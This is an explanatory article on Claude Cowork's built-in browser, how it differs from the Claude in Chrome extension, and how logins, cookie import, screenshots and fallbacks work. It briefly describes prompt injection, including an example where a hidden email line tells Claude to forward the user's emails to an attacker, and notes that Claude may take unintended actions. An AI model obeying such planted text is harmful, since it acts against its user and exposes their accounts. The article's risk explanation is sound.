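# Claude Cowork's built-in browser and its relation to the Chrome extension

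## What Anthropic released in August 2026

Claude Cowork is an AI agent for office work from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A user describes a result, such as a spreadsheet of last month's expenses, and Claude plans the steps and carries them out with the user's files, apps and websites. On 26 August 2026, Anthropic added a web browser to Cowork. It opens in a panel beside the task in the Claude desktop app, and Claude operates it while the user does something else. Before that, Claude usually reached websites in Cowork through the user's own copy of Google Chrome, using an extension called Claude in Chrome. Anthropic kept the extension, so Cowork can now use two browsers, which differ mainly in whose logins they hold.

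### Cowork, browser agents and connectors

Cowork grew out of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), developers had begun to use Claude Code for almost everything besides code, and the company built Cowork so that other people could work with Claude in the same way. The user gives Claude access to a folder, states a goal and can then leave it to plan the work, carry it out and report its progress. The examples in Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* include listing expenses from a pile of screenshots and renaming every file in a messy downloads folder to match its contents. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork AI agent is now available on mobile and web* cites Anthropic figures showing that, by July 2026, roughly half of all use was for business operations and content creation, which includes jobs like reconciling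 a quarter's spending or building a client presentation from call transcripts.

Cowork first ran on the user's own Mac, inside a virtual machine (a sealed-off simulated computer). It now runs on Anthropic's servers, according to the company's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, and a task continues after the user closes the laptop. But Claude reaches local files and browsers through the desktop app, which has to stay open.

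A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them by clicking, typing and navigating. The model requests an action, such as opening a page, and software performs it and returns the page's content. The model then uses that content to choose its next action, and the process repeats. With web search, which Anthropic includes even in its free plan, Claude can read text but can't fill in forms or press buttons.

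Suppose a bookkeeper wants this month's invoices from a supplier's portal. If the portal has a connector, a direct link between Claude and the service's data, Claude can request the invoices without loading a page. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Cowork*, Claude tries connectors first because they are faster and more precise than working on screen. But many vendor portals, internal dashboards and older systems have no connector. If the supplier's portal has none, Claude can use the Chrome extension to open it in the bookkeeper's own Chrome, where the bookkeeper is already signed in. Claude can also open the portal in the built-in browser, a separate browser that starts with none of the bookkeeper's logins, so the bookkeeper has to sign in there or copy a login across. As a last resort, Claude can control the mouse and keyboard on the bookkeeper's own screen, which Anthropic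 calls computer use and still labels a research preview.

Copying a login means copying a session cookie, a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser when someone signs in. The browser sends it back with each later request so the site recognises the user without asking for the password again. Anyone with a valid copy can often use the account too.

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content an AI reads, to make it act against its user's wishes. The instructions may be in a web page, an email or a form field, and the user may never see them. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives an example in which a user asks for draft replies to some emails, and a hidden line in one of them tells Claude to forward the others to the attacker. Both browsers carry this risk, and the harm a successful attack can do depends a good deal on which accounts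 the browser is signed in to.

### From the Chrome pilot to a separate browser

The extension is older than Cowork. Anthropic announced it as Claude for Chrome on 26 August 2025, and Anthropic's *Release Notes* from that time describes it as an experimental extension that let Claude read, click and navigate websites alongside the user. Anthropic kept the pilot small while it worked on defences against prompt injection. It then opened a beta to Max subscribers on 24 November 2025 and to all paying subscribers on 18 December, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. The December update also let people start a task in the desktop app and have Claude do the web part in Chrome.

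Cowork inherited that arrangement when it launched on 12 January 2026 as a research preview for Max subscribers on macOS. Pro subscribers got access on 16 January, Team and Enterprise customers on 23 January and Windows users on 10 February, and Anthropic declared the product generally available on 9 April. Cowork had no browser of its own during this period. When Anthropic extended it to the web and to phones on 7 July, The Decoder still listed browser control through Claude in Chrome among the functions that needed the desktop app. People who prefer another browser had to install Chrome or do without browser control, because the extension does not run in Edge, Brave or other browsers built on Chromium, the open-source code beneath Chrome.

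In mid-July 2026, before Cowork had a built-in browser, Anthropic was promoting one in Claude Code's desktop app. Claude could use it to open documentation, designs or any other site. Hall's *Anthropic highlights Claude Code's in-app browser on the desktop* quotes the company's documentation, which says that, unlike the extension, the in-app browser has a clean profile with none of the user's saved logins or history. Anthropic recommends it for testing one's own app and for sites that do not need the user's identity, and recommends Claude in Chrome for work in the user's own accounts. Cowork's browser, which follows much the same division, came about a month and a half later, according to 凤凰网's *Cowork内置浏览器上线，网友：总算跟上时代了* (2026). That report also includes comments from users who could not see what was new, because OpenAI's coding agent Codex had had a built-in browser since April.

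Meanwhile Anthropic was tying the extension more closely to Cowork. Until August a conversation in the extension's side panel stood apart from those in the Claude apps, and neither its history nor its context carried over. On 12 August 2026 Anthropic turned the panel into a Cowork session, as it announced in Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. Someone can now ask Claude in Chrome to collect amounts and dates from several vendor portals, then open the same session in the desktop app and add last month's budget from a local file. Max and Team customers had the new panel at once, and Pro subscribers were to get it over the following weeks. (The name invites confusion. The extension's side panel is part of the Chrome window, whereas the built-in browser appears in a side panel of the Claude desktop app.)

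Anthropic's blog dates two announcements to 26 August 2026, exactly a year after the pilot. One introduced the built-in browser, which opens without any setup when a Cowork task needs a website. Claude can use it to fill in a form, copy figures from a dashboard or work through a portal that has no connector. Anthropic wrote in *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* that many web tasks "don't need your browser, just a browser". The other announcement made Claude in Chrome generally available on every paid plan. All paying subscribers had been able to use the beta since December, so the larger practical change was in how Claude asks for permission. Claude in Chrome now approves actions by itself if an automated check finds that they are safe and match the user's request, though users can switch this off and go back to approving actions one by one. Anthropic said its improved defences against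 prompt injection had given it the confidence for the wider release.

### Plans and operating systems

At launch, Anthropic rolled out the built-in browser over about a week to the Pro, Max and Team plans, in the desktop app for macOS, Windows and Linux (the Linux app is a beta). It was on by default once it reached a user. Enterprise customers could have it on the day of the announcement, and their administrators controlled the setting. Free accounts have never had it. Anthropic's current help page, *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, lists the same operating systems and nearly the same plans. The prices below come from the product page and exclude tax.

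| Plan | Monthly price | Built-in browser at launch | Built-in browser now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | none | No | No |
| Pro | $20, or $17 with annual payment | Rollout over about a week | Yes |
| Max | $100 | Rollout over about a week | Yes |
| Ultra | $200 | As for Max, under the name Max 20x | Yes |
| Team | $20 per seat | Rollout over about a week | Yes, unless an owner turns it off |
| Enterprise | varies | Same day, under administrators' control | Yes, unless an owner turns it off |

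The Ultra plan on the list is the former Max 20x, which Anthropic renamed on 30 October 2026, when it also renamed Max 5x to Max. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported that prices and weekly usage limits stayed the same. The renaming therefore did not make the browser available to anyone who wasn't already eligible for it.

Anthropic's availability lists include Linux, but the requirements in its introductory guide mention only macOS and Windows for browser use, so Linux users may want to check before relying on the browser. Claude has no built-in browser on phones or the web, but users can direct the desktop app's browser from either one while that app is open and online.

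Three weeks after releasing the browser, Anthropic made a bigger change to Cowork. On 16 September 2026 it began merging Cowork with Claude's ordinary chat, which it announced in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* and in that day's release notes, under the heading "Claude Cowork comes to every conversation". Users no longer pick a mode before typing. Any conversation can become a Cowork task, and Claude can then open the browser. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant*, reported that Claude Code stays separate for now and that the rollout would start with Pro and Max, then move to Team and Free.

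Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers are still getting the merged version gradually, and Team and Enterprise customers have it if their organisation has switched it on. Anyone whose message box still offers "Chat" and "Cowork" has the older layout and has to select "Cowork" to hand over a task. The merger may change less for free accounts than its title implies. Anthropic's current table of plans doesn't include handing off tasks or Claude in Chrome for Free users, so a merged layout alone would not give them a browser agent.

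### Why the browser did not replace the extension

Some coverage of the launch implied that the built-in browser had replaced the Chrome extension. TNW's *Claude now has its own browser* (2026) ran under the headline "Claude now has its own browser and no longer needs the Chrome extension." This is fair for new users, who can now give Cowork a web task without installing the extension, which they could not do before the launch. But the article goes further and describes the new browser as on by default for users of all paid plans, who can "switch back" to the extension in settings.

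Anthropic wrote in its launch post that the Claude in Chrome extension would keep working and would remain the default for people who already used it, and that Claude would use the built-in browser for everyone else. Existing users of the extension would have to change a setting to make the built-in browser their default. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* correctly notes that Claude no longer has to borrow the user's browser for many web tasks. Anthropic still recommends the extension for work on a page the user already has open, such as an inbox or a customer database. The extension is also the only option of the two for people who use Claude on the web without the desktop app.

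Anthropic's releases in August 2026 suggest that it did not intend Cowork's built-in browser to replace the Chrome extension. It rebuilt the extension's side panel on 12 August and took the extension out of beta two weeks later, the same day the built-in browser appeared. Anthropic would have been unlikely to do this if it planned to retire the extension. According to the current help page, which has been updated to include the Ultra plan, Claude in Chrome is still the default for people who already use it.

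## Choosing a browser and handing over a web task

When a user has both browsers, Claude uses the one selected in the Preferred browser setting unless the request names the other. The best choice for a task usually depends on whether it needs a login and, if so, which browser is already signed in.

### A connector first, then a browser

If a service has a connector that can do the job, Claude doesn't need a browser. But a connector may not cover everything the website does. For example, Claude might be able to read orders through the connector but have to open the site to change a delivery address.

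For other tasks, Anthropic said in its launch post that the built-in browser suits those the user can hand over, while Claude in Chrome suits work on a page the user already has open.

Anthropic gives collecting a month's invoices from a vendor portal as an example of a task to hand over to Claude. The portal needs a login, but a bookkeeper can sign in once in the built-in browser, and the rest of the job doesn't depend on what is open in Chrome. But the login stays in the built-in browser, and Claude can use it in later Cowork sessions on the same computer. This matters little if the portal only shows invoices, but the bookkeeper may prefer to sign out afterwards if it also lets customers place orders or change payment details.

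Comparing public prices needs no login, so the built-in browser is again the natural choice. It is also safer if the user hasn't signed in to other sites there, because a malicious page would have no accounts to misuse. Ordinary web search may be enough for a few list prices, but a browser is useful when a shop shows the price only after the visitor picks a size or enters a postcode. The extension can also do this job, though the job doesn't require the user's own Chrome. Its product page, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome*, suggests using it to visit competitors' sites, collect their prices and features, and turn them into a PowerPoint deck.

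The third case is a customer record that a salesperson already has open in a customer relationship management (CRM) system. The extension is the better choice here because Claude can read the open tab and work under the salesperson's existing login. The built-in browser would need a separate sign-in, would have to load the page again and would miss any unsaved changes. In a longer version of this task on Anthropic's product page, Claude reads the user's calendar, matches the people at each meeting to contacts in Salesforce and drafts a log entry for each call. The user adds notes and approves the entries before Claude creates anything.

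Anthropic's advice on this last case is hard to reconcile with its warnings. In its guide to the built-in browser, Anthropic strongly advises against using either browser for anything involving financial accounts, medical information or other people's personal data. CRMs and inboxes consist largely of other people's personal data, yet Anthropic recommends the extension for both. On a cautious reading, Claude can draft such changes while the user watches and approves them, but should not have access to records with health or payment details.

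The two browsers also overlap more than the launch post suggests. They have the same browsing capabilities, and the extension can work unattended too. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, Claude keeps going when the user switches to another tab, as long as Chrome stays open, and it puts the tabs it opens into their own coloured group. The user can drag more tabs into that group for Claude to read together, which helps when comparing pages that are already open. In the extension's older "classic" side panel, the user can also record the steps of a routine for Claude to repeat.

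### From request to result

Suppose the bookkeeper chooses the built-in browser and asks Claude to collect October's invoices from the supplier's portal and save them in the month's folder. Claude should also list each invoice's number, date and amount in a spreadsheet. Claude finds no connector for the portal, so the browser opens in the side panel next to the conversation. The first time this happens, the app offers to import cookies from the bookkeeper's usual browser. The bookkeeper can decline and sign in to the portal in the panel.

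Claude asks for permission before it first acts on the portal. It then reads the page, clicks the invoices link and reads the page that loads. It types the October dates into the search form, reads the results and opens the first invoice. Automated checks compare its actions with the request as it works.

The bookkeeper can watch all this in the panel or do something else, on the same computer or away from it. Links that Claude leaves in the conversation open in the same panel, so the bookkeeper can look at a particular invoice without searching for it again. Anthropic recommends closely watching tasks with real consequences and stopping them if something looks wrong. Claude can save copies of invoices unattended at little risk, but placing an order has real consequences.

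When Claude finishes, the bookkeeper should have the files and the spreadsheet. The first thing to check is whether the number of invoices matches the portal's list, because the spreadsheet will look complete even if Claude missed a second page of results. Anthropic warns on the extension's product page that Claude may hallucinate and take actions the user did not intend, and the same model operates both browsers.

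### Why the computer has to stay on

The Cowork session runs on Anthropic's servers, but the portal's pages load in the desktop app on the bookkeeper's computer. If the bookkeeper closes the laptop halfway through, the session keeps running but Claude can no longer use the browser. The app therefore has to stay open and online, even if the bookkeeper sends instructions from a phone.

In *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork*, Voorhees (2026) contrasted this with the browser in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for general office work. That browser runs in the cloud, so a task can continue after the user shuts their laptop.

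For a scheduled task to run in the built-in browser, the computer must be awake and the Claude app must be running. *How to Use Claude Co-work's Built-In Browser for Real Work*, a blog post by the software vendor MindStudio, suggests having Claude check every week whether the user's software subscriptions are still worth paying for. Someone who carries a laptop to and from work would do better to schedule this check for office hours than for six on Monday morning, because the laptop is more likely to be awake then.

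Anthropic's instructions conflict on whether the extension also needs the desktop app to be open. According to its help pages on the built-in browser, sessions on the web or a phone can use Claude in Chrome while the desktop app is closed, although they must be connected to a desktop. According to the extension's introductory guide, anyone who wants to control Chrome from another device or app still needs the desktop app open. That guide still describes the built-in browser as "rolling out gradually this week", so parts of it are probably out of date. Until Anthropic corrects one or the other, it is safest to leave the app open with either browser.

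### The Preferred browser setting

In the desktop app, users can change which browser Cowork uses under Settings > Cowork > Preferred browser. The options are "Built-in browser" and "Chrome (Claude in Chrome)". (The extension's product page gives the path as Settings > Capabilities, but the launch post and help pages give it as Settings > Cowork.) If one option is missing on a Team or Enterprise plan, an administrator may have turned that browser off. The setting also applies to tasks that start on the web or a phone.

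According to Anthropic's guide for administrators, what Claude does when the preferred browser isn't available depends on whether the user asked for a browser in general or for a particular one.

| | Built-in browser | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Default for | People without the extension, or new to browser use in Cowork | People who already use the extension |
| What it needs | Claude Desktop open and online | Chrome open, with the extension |
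| Unavailable, after a general request | Claude tells the user and continues in Chrome | Claude tells the user and continues in the built-in browser |
| Unavailable, after a request by name | Claude tells the user and asks before using Chrome | Claude tells the user and asks before using the built-in browser |

The rule for general requests is convenient, but it can move a task into a browser with different logins. For example, someone might choose the built-in browser to keep Claude away from their accounts in Chrome. They then ask Claude from their phone to look up a few prices on the web. At the office, the Claude app is closed, but Chrome is open with the extension installed. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude tells them that their preferred browser is offline and continues in Chrome, where they are signed in to email and other accounts. Claude still asks before acting on a new site, but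 it doesn't ask before switching browsers.

If the request includes "use the built-in browser", Claude has to ask before it switches to Chrome. Anyone who never wants Claude to use their own Chrome can remove the extension.

Switching from Chrome to the built-in browser is mostly a nuisance. If Chrome isn't running and Claude continues in the built-in browser, it will probably reach a login page, because the user is signed in to their accounts in Chrome.

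People who want to use the extension from the desktop app also have to turn it on in the app's list of connectors, although it works through web pages and isn't a connector in the usual sense. The extension's introductory guide describes it as off by default in each conversation, so if it seems to be missing, it may just need turning on.

### How web tasks fail

A sleeping computer is probably the easiest failure to recognise, because Claude reports that the browser is offline. The fallback rules then apply. If both browsers are on the sleeping machine, Claude can use only web search and whatever connectors it can still reach. Anthropic doesn't explain in its guide what happens to a half-completed form, so after waking the computer, the user should check how far Claude got before telling it to continue. Otherwise Claude might submit the same form twice.

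If the login has expired, the browser still works, but the portal shows its sign-in page instead of the invoices, and Claude stops there. The user can sign in again in the panel and ask Claude to continue. With the extension on macOS, a beta feature also lets Claude request the login from the password manager 1Password. The user approves the request, for example with a fingerprint, and 1Password fills in the password without showing it to Claude.

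Claude will probably also stop at a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that sites use to keep out automated visitors. Anthropic doesn't cover CAPTCHAs in its guides to the two browsers or on its troubleshooting page, but users will probably have to solve them by hand. Since users can sign in by hand in the built-in browser's panel, they should be able to solve a CAPTCHA there too and then let Claude continue.

By default, Anthropic blocks Claude from banks and other financial services, investment platforms, cryptocurrency exchanges, adult content and pirated content, according to its *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* page. Claude may also be unable to open a site because the user hasn't given permission for it or an administrator has restricted it. Repeating the request won't fix any of these problems. If Claude can open a page but not see it, the problem is often temporary, and Anthropic recommends refreshing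 the page or giving a script-heavy site a moment to load. Other Chrome extensions can also interfere with Claude, which the built-in browser should avoid because it is separate from Chrome.

Browsing is slow even when everything works. MindStudio describes a task in which Claude clicked through retailers' sites to find products similar to a shoe in a picture. The task took about 20 minutes and reportedly turned up more options than an ordinary search would have. But MindStudio doesn't name the tester, count the products or compare the time with a person's, so the figure is only an anecdote. Voorhees had no access to the built-in browser and relied on Anthropic's documentation to compare it with OpenAI's. Neither article is a reliable hands-on test, so someone planning to hand over a monthly job can learn more by timing Claude on one supplier first.

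Anthropic warns that browser work takes more computing power than chat and counts against the same plan limits, and that long tasks may use even more. This is another reason to prefer a connector where there is one. For complicated jobs, Anthropic suggests breaking the work into smaller steps, which also makes it easier to see where something went wrong.

### Sites that refuse AI agents

Some sites may block Claude whichever browser it uses. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, gives three reasons: a site may block agents for security, mistake them for scrapers (programs that copy pages in bulk) or block them manually. These defences don't always work. According to MindStudio, the built-in browser compiled a report from a list of accounts on X, which resists scraping. That was one case, and being able to access a site doesn't mean Claude has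 permission to do so.

Amazon has gone furthest in refusing permission. On the evening of 20 September 2026, it began blocking Muse, a Meta AI assistant that can shop for its users. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency concerns, and that it had first asked Meta to remove the site from the assistant. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that read "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant can't see passwords or payment methods.

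Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use because it had few other tools. Websites usually tell automated visitors to stay away in a file called robots.txt, which lists them by name. But Manic (2026) pointed out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Muse had given Amazon no name to list. Amazon had also just lost in court when it tried to use anti-hacking law against a similar agent.

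That agent belongs to Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser came out in 2025 with an assistant that can shop on Amazon under the user's account. Amazon objected before and after the release, and in November 2025 it sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction against using the assistant on Amazon's site, but the appeals court put the injunction on hold.

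On 4 August 2026 a three-judge panel of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, with Smith (2026) writing the opinion. The federal law applies to whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the judges had to decide who had accessed Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step but never contact Amazon's servers. The panel treated the assistant as a tool and concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon.

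Amazon had argued that the assistant acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so its actions should count as Perplexity's. The panel answered that sending instructions is not by itself the same as entering Amazon's computers. It added that the law is mainly a criminal statute, so courts must read its ambiguous parts narrowly. It also said Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

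Claude's built-in browser has a similar design, with pages loading on the user's computer while the session that directs the work runs on Anthropic's servers. The reasoning seems to favour Anthropic as well, but the panel ruled only on the meaning of "access" and the evidence in this case. It did not decide whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gains access, or whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. In a footnote, Smith added that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its users accept.

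Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, which Constantin describes as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no later ruling.

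The shift to contract law matters to users because they are the ones who accepted the shop's terms. If a site enforces a ban on agents, the customer's account may be at risk even if nobody has broken a hacking law. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. When Claude meets a notice like Amazon's, switching to the other browser doesn't change the terms, but the user can do that step by hand or look for a connector that the site's owner supports.

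## What stays separate and how logins get in

Claude can use the bookkeeper's account on the supplier's portal once the bookkeeper signs in by hand or copies a login across. Its access to other accounts and data depends largely on what the browser's profile contains.

### What a separate profile isolates

A browser profile is a set of files that holds the user's bookmarks, history, saved passwords, cookies and a record of open tabs. The built-in browser has its own profile. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that Claude never sees the tabs, bookmarks or passwords in the user's browser. The extension works inside the user's existing profile.

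Because the tabs are separate, Claude can't read a half-written email in Chrome or close it by mistake. Bookmarks and history can show where someone banks or which clinic they use. Chrome can fill in a login form with a saved password, so an agent that lands on a login page may only have to press a button to sign in. The built-in browser has none of Chrome's saved passwords. Cookies matter most because they keep the user signed in.

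People who prefer the extension can get much of this isolation from a second Chrome profile. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends using a profile without access to sensitive accounts, such as banking, healthcare and government services. The user has to create that profile, install the extension in it and remember to use it, whereas the built-in browser is separate by default.

The separation covers only browser data. Claude still has the folders and connectors that the user gave it for the task. For example, if someone has connected their email to Claude, it can still access that email even if the built-in browser isn't logged in to the account. The browser also runs on the user's computer and network, so it can probably open internal company pages that don't require a login.

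A login can also come from a client certificate, a digital ID stored on the computer that some company sites accept instead of a password or in addition to one. According to Anthropic's settings reference for companies that run Claude through a provider such as Amazon's cloud, the built-in browser in those deployments used to offer a certificate to any site that requested one. Current versions offer one only to sites an administrator has listed.

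### Why a copied cookie opens the account

When the bookkeeper signs in to the portal, the site starts a session with a long random identifier, which the browser stores as the session cookie. The site then uses only that identifier to match each request to an account.

A copy of the cookie in another browser therefore usually opens the same account, even if signing in required a one-time code. Claude doesn't learn the password, so it can't sign in again after the session ends or try the same password elsewhere. It also can't change the password on many sites, because they ask for the current one first. But Claude can do almost everything else the bookkeeper can do on the portal, including ordering goods if the bookkeeper can, because a session cookie has no read-only version. Some suppliers allow several users per customer, in which case the bookkeeper could give Claude a second login that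 can only view invoices.

A copied login doesn't work on every site. Some sites store part of the login in the browser outside its cookies, which may be why the import also copies what Anthropic calls site data. Other sites tie a session to one browser or device so that stolen cookies won't work, and they may also reject cookies the user copied deliberately. The user then has to sign in by hand.

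### Signing in by hand or importing cookies

To sign in by hand, the user opens the site's login page in the side panel and fills it in as in any other browser. This adds one login at a time, and each login starts a new session that the user can end later without losing the one in Chrome. The password belongs in the site's form, not in the conversation with Claude, because Anthropic saves the conversation to the user's account.

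Voorhees noted that ChatGPT separates the login from the model's activity. Anthropic describes no such separation for the built-in browser, so signing in is safer while Claude is waiting than while it is working on the page.

If the bookkeeper signs in to the portal with a button such as "Sign in with Google", the built-in browser will usually be logged in to the Google account too, even if the bookkeeper meant to log in only to the portal. The Google login may also open the bookkeeper's email and other sites. Pop-up sign-ins of this kind work in the closely related browser in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's guide to that part of the desktop app.

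Alternatively, the user can import cookies when the app offers to do so, which happens when the built-in browser first opens. The user clicks "Import cookies", chooses a browser, reviews a list of sites and confirms. Since the launch, Anthropic has added more browsers to import from on macOS and Linux, but none on Windows.

| System | Import possible from, August 2026 | Import possible from, 25 November 2026 |
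|---|---|---|
| macOS | Chrome, Edge, Firefox | Chrome, Edge, Brave, Chromium, Firefox |
| Windows | Firefox | Firefox |
| Linux (beta) | Firefox | Chrome, Edge, Brave, Chromium, Firefox |

Nobody can import from Safari, so a Mac user who browses only with Safari has to sign in by hand.

For a single portal, signing in by hand is probably less work than importing cookies, because importing means first clearing every other site on the list. Importing saves more time if Claude will visit eight or ten vendor portals every month.

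### Why Windows users can import only from Firefox

Chrome's own security may be the reason. Google (2024) announced that Chrome 127 would add a new layer of encryption for cookies on Windows. Until then, Windows had protected Chrome's cookies from other users of the computer, but not from other programs run by the same user. Under the new system, Chrome encrypts its cookies together with a record of which app they belong to. A service with system privileges checks the identity of any program that asks to decrypt them, and requests from other apps fail. Google added this protection to stop malware from stealing cookies, but it would also apply to the Claude app.

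The history of the import feature gives this explanation some support. In August, Linux users could also import only from Firefox. Google introduced the new encryption only on Windows, so it can't explain the limit on Linux, and Anthropic may not have finished the feature. By 25 November, Anthropic had added Chrome and three related browsers on Linux but none of them on Windows, as one would expect if Windows were harder to support.

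Anthropic doesn't give a reason in its launch post or help pages, so Chrome's encryption is a likely but unconfirmed explanation. It also doesn't explain why Edge is missing on Windows, though Edge is built on Chromium too and may have similar protection.

Windows users whose logins are in Chrome or Edge can still sign in by hand. They could also sign in to the sites in Firefox and import the cookies, but this would take longer and give Claude the same access.

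### The changed default

At launch, Anthropic left the most sensitive logins unchecked by default, so users had to add banking, email and single sign-on sites to the import themselves. Single sign-on means using one account, often a work account, to sign in to many services. Anthropic's launch post and its help page, as updated on 26 August 2026, both describe this rule, and eWeek repeated it on 31 August.

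By 25 November the rule on the help page had changed. Every site on the list now starts selected, and Anthropic tells users to clear any they don't want. Banking, email and sign-in provider sites have labels and come first, which makes them easier to notice, but someone who confirms without reading the list now copies the logins for those sites too.

Anthropic seems to have made the change without announcing it. Its release notes up to 12 November have no entry about cookie import. *Set up browser use in Claude Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans* had no section on cookie import as of its 5 October update, but by 25 November it explained how an organisation can switch import off. The new default may have arrived with that section, but nothing confirms this. The documents only place the change between the end of August and 25 November and give no reason for it.

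The reason may be convenience. If a user imports a work site but not the account they use to sign in to it, Claude may reach a login page as soon as the site checks the user's identity through that account. This is a guess, and it wouldn't explain why Anthropic also preselects banks.

Suppose someone is signed in to 12 sites in their usual browser. Three are sensitive: a bank, a webmail account and the Microsoft account they use to sign in to other services. They click through the import without changing anything. Under the August rule they would have copied nine logins, assuming the other nine sites were preselected, which Anthropic did not state. Under the November rule they copy all 12. To leave out the three sensitive logins, they have to clear three boxes at the top of the list.

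The difference is larger than three sites out of 12 because most services send password resets by email, so whoever controls the webmail account can often take over other accounts. The Microsoft account may also open services that weren't on the list.

Claude may also be able to use an imported bank login more easily than some of Anthropic's documentation implies. According to the extension's troubleshooting page, Claude can't open bank sites by default. But according to the safety guide, as of 29 November, Claude asks for permission before it opens financial sites, and the guide lists only adult and pirated content as examples of blocked sites. If the safety guide is right, one approval could be enough to let Claude into the imported bank account.

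The new default also conflicts with Anthropic's advice to keep both browsers away from sensitive information. Someone who follows that advice would have to clear at least the bank and probably the webmail account. People in the United States who only want Claude to look at their balances can use Personal Finance instead of importing a bank login. It links bank and card accounts to Claude, and Anthropic released it in beta on 5 November for Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers.

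### Whether the browser is only for public information

Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Quietly Cutting Google Out of the Equation* reported at launch that the browser has no access to logins for email, banking and other services unless the user enters them manually. It concluded from this that the browser is designed for quick searches of public information.

The first part was incomplete even then, because users could import cookies as well as type in passwords. The conclusion doesn't match the uses Anthropic gave in its launch post, which include copying numbers from a dashboard and collecting a month's invoices from a vendor portal, since few companies make either public. Anthropic would also have had little reason to build cookie import or save logins between tasks if it had meant the browser only for public pages.

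Gizmodo's description fits the browser before anyone signs in, and public pages are still its safest use. But since the default changed, a user can give Claude access to their email by accepting the import as offered.

### How long logins last and how to remove them

eWeek called the built-in browser "disposable", which may suggest that it forgets everything after each task. It doesn't, as the same article goes on to explain. If the bookkeeper signs in to the portal in October, Claude can open it in November without asking for the login again, provided the site hasn't ended the session. The November task needn't have anything to do with invoices.

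The login stays on the computer where the user signed in. A second computer with the Claude app has its own built-in browser, so the bookkeeper would have to sign in again there. But a task that starts on a phone and uses the office computer's browser can use its logins.

Saved logins are convenient for monthly work, but signed-in accounts tend to accumulate. Someone who signs in to one new portal a week has about 50 logins in the browser after a year, minus any that have expired. If a malicious page misleads Claude during an unrelated price comparison, all of those accounts are exposed.

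Imported cookies and site data stay until they expire or the user clears the browsing data, even if an organisation later switches import off, according to Anthropic's current guide for administrators. Anthropic's Cowork guides don't explain where to clear them. In Claude Code, the command is "Clear browsing data" in the browser's ⋮ menu, so that is a good place to look in Cowork too. The same menu has a "Keep cookies" option, which controls whether logins are kept when the user quits the app. Anthropic's *Week 28 · July 6–10, 2026* (2026) already mentions a similar choice in announcing the Claude Code browser.

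Clearing the browsing data should remove every login from the built-in browser. To remove just one, the user can open the site in the side panel and sign out. If the login was imported from Chrome, this may also sign them out there, because both browsers hold the same session. Clearing the data avoids this because it deletes only the built-in browser's copy, but the session stays active on the site. A user who has lost track of their copies can sign out on all devices, if the site offers that option, as many do.

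Turning off the built-in browser or switching to the extension does not clear the built-in browser's logins. Anyone who wants them gone should delete them before changing the setting.

### What screenshots capture

Claude views web pages partly through screenshots. In its safety guide for the extension, Anthropic says that a screenshot captures everything visible in the tab where Claude is working and becomes part of the conversation. If Claude opens an invoice to read the total, the screenshot may also show the supplier's bank details and the name of the person who placed the order.

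The choice of browser affects what screenshots can capture. The extension takes a screenshot of the active tab when the user opens its side panel, so it may capture a medical letter or a colleague's salary before the user has asked for anything. The built-in browser contains only pages that the user or Claude opened there. Those can include private pages, but a page doesn't appear there just because the user has it open in Chrome.

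Anthropic may also keep some screenshots outside the conversation. Both browsers run automated checks on Claude's actions. These checks can use the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy of it in its record of the check. Anthropic doesn't explain in either guide how long it keeps these copies or whether deleting the conversation deletes them, so people who handle confidential data should ask before relying on either browser.

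Clearing the browser's cookies doesn't remove screenshots from a conversation. Cowork sessions are part of the user's Claude account, and the user can open them on other devices. Someone who let Claude read a page with a client's address may therefore want to delete the conversation as well as the login.

Anthropic can also receive the addresses of sites a user visits. In deployments where a company uses its own provider, the app checks public addresses against Anthropic's list of unsafe sites. According to Anthropic's settings reference, the app first removes the query, the part of an address that may contain search terms. In most of these deployments, it also sends no account or device identifier. Addresses inside a company's private network stay on the device. If the check fails, people can still use the site, but Claude can't work with it.

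### How 1Password fills in a login

Extension users on a Mac can also let 1Password fill in a login for Claude. MacRumors' *1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (2026) dates the feature to 16 July, six weeks before the built-in browser appeared.

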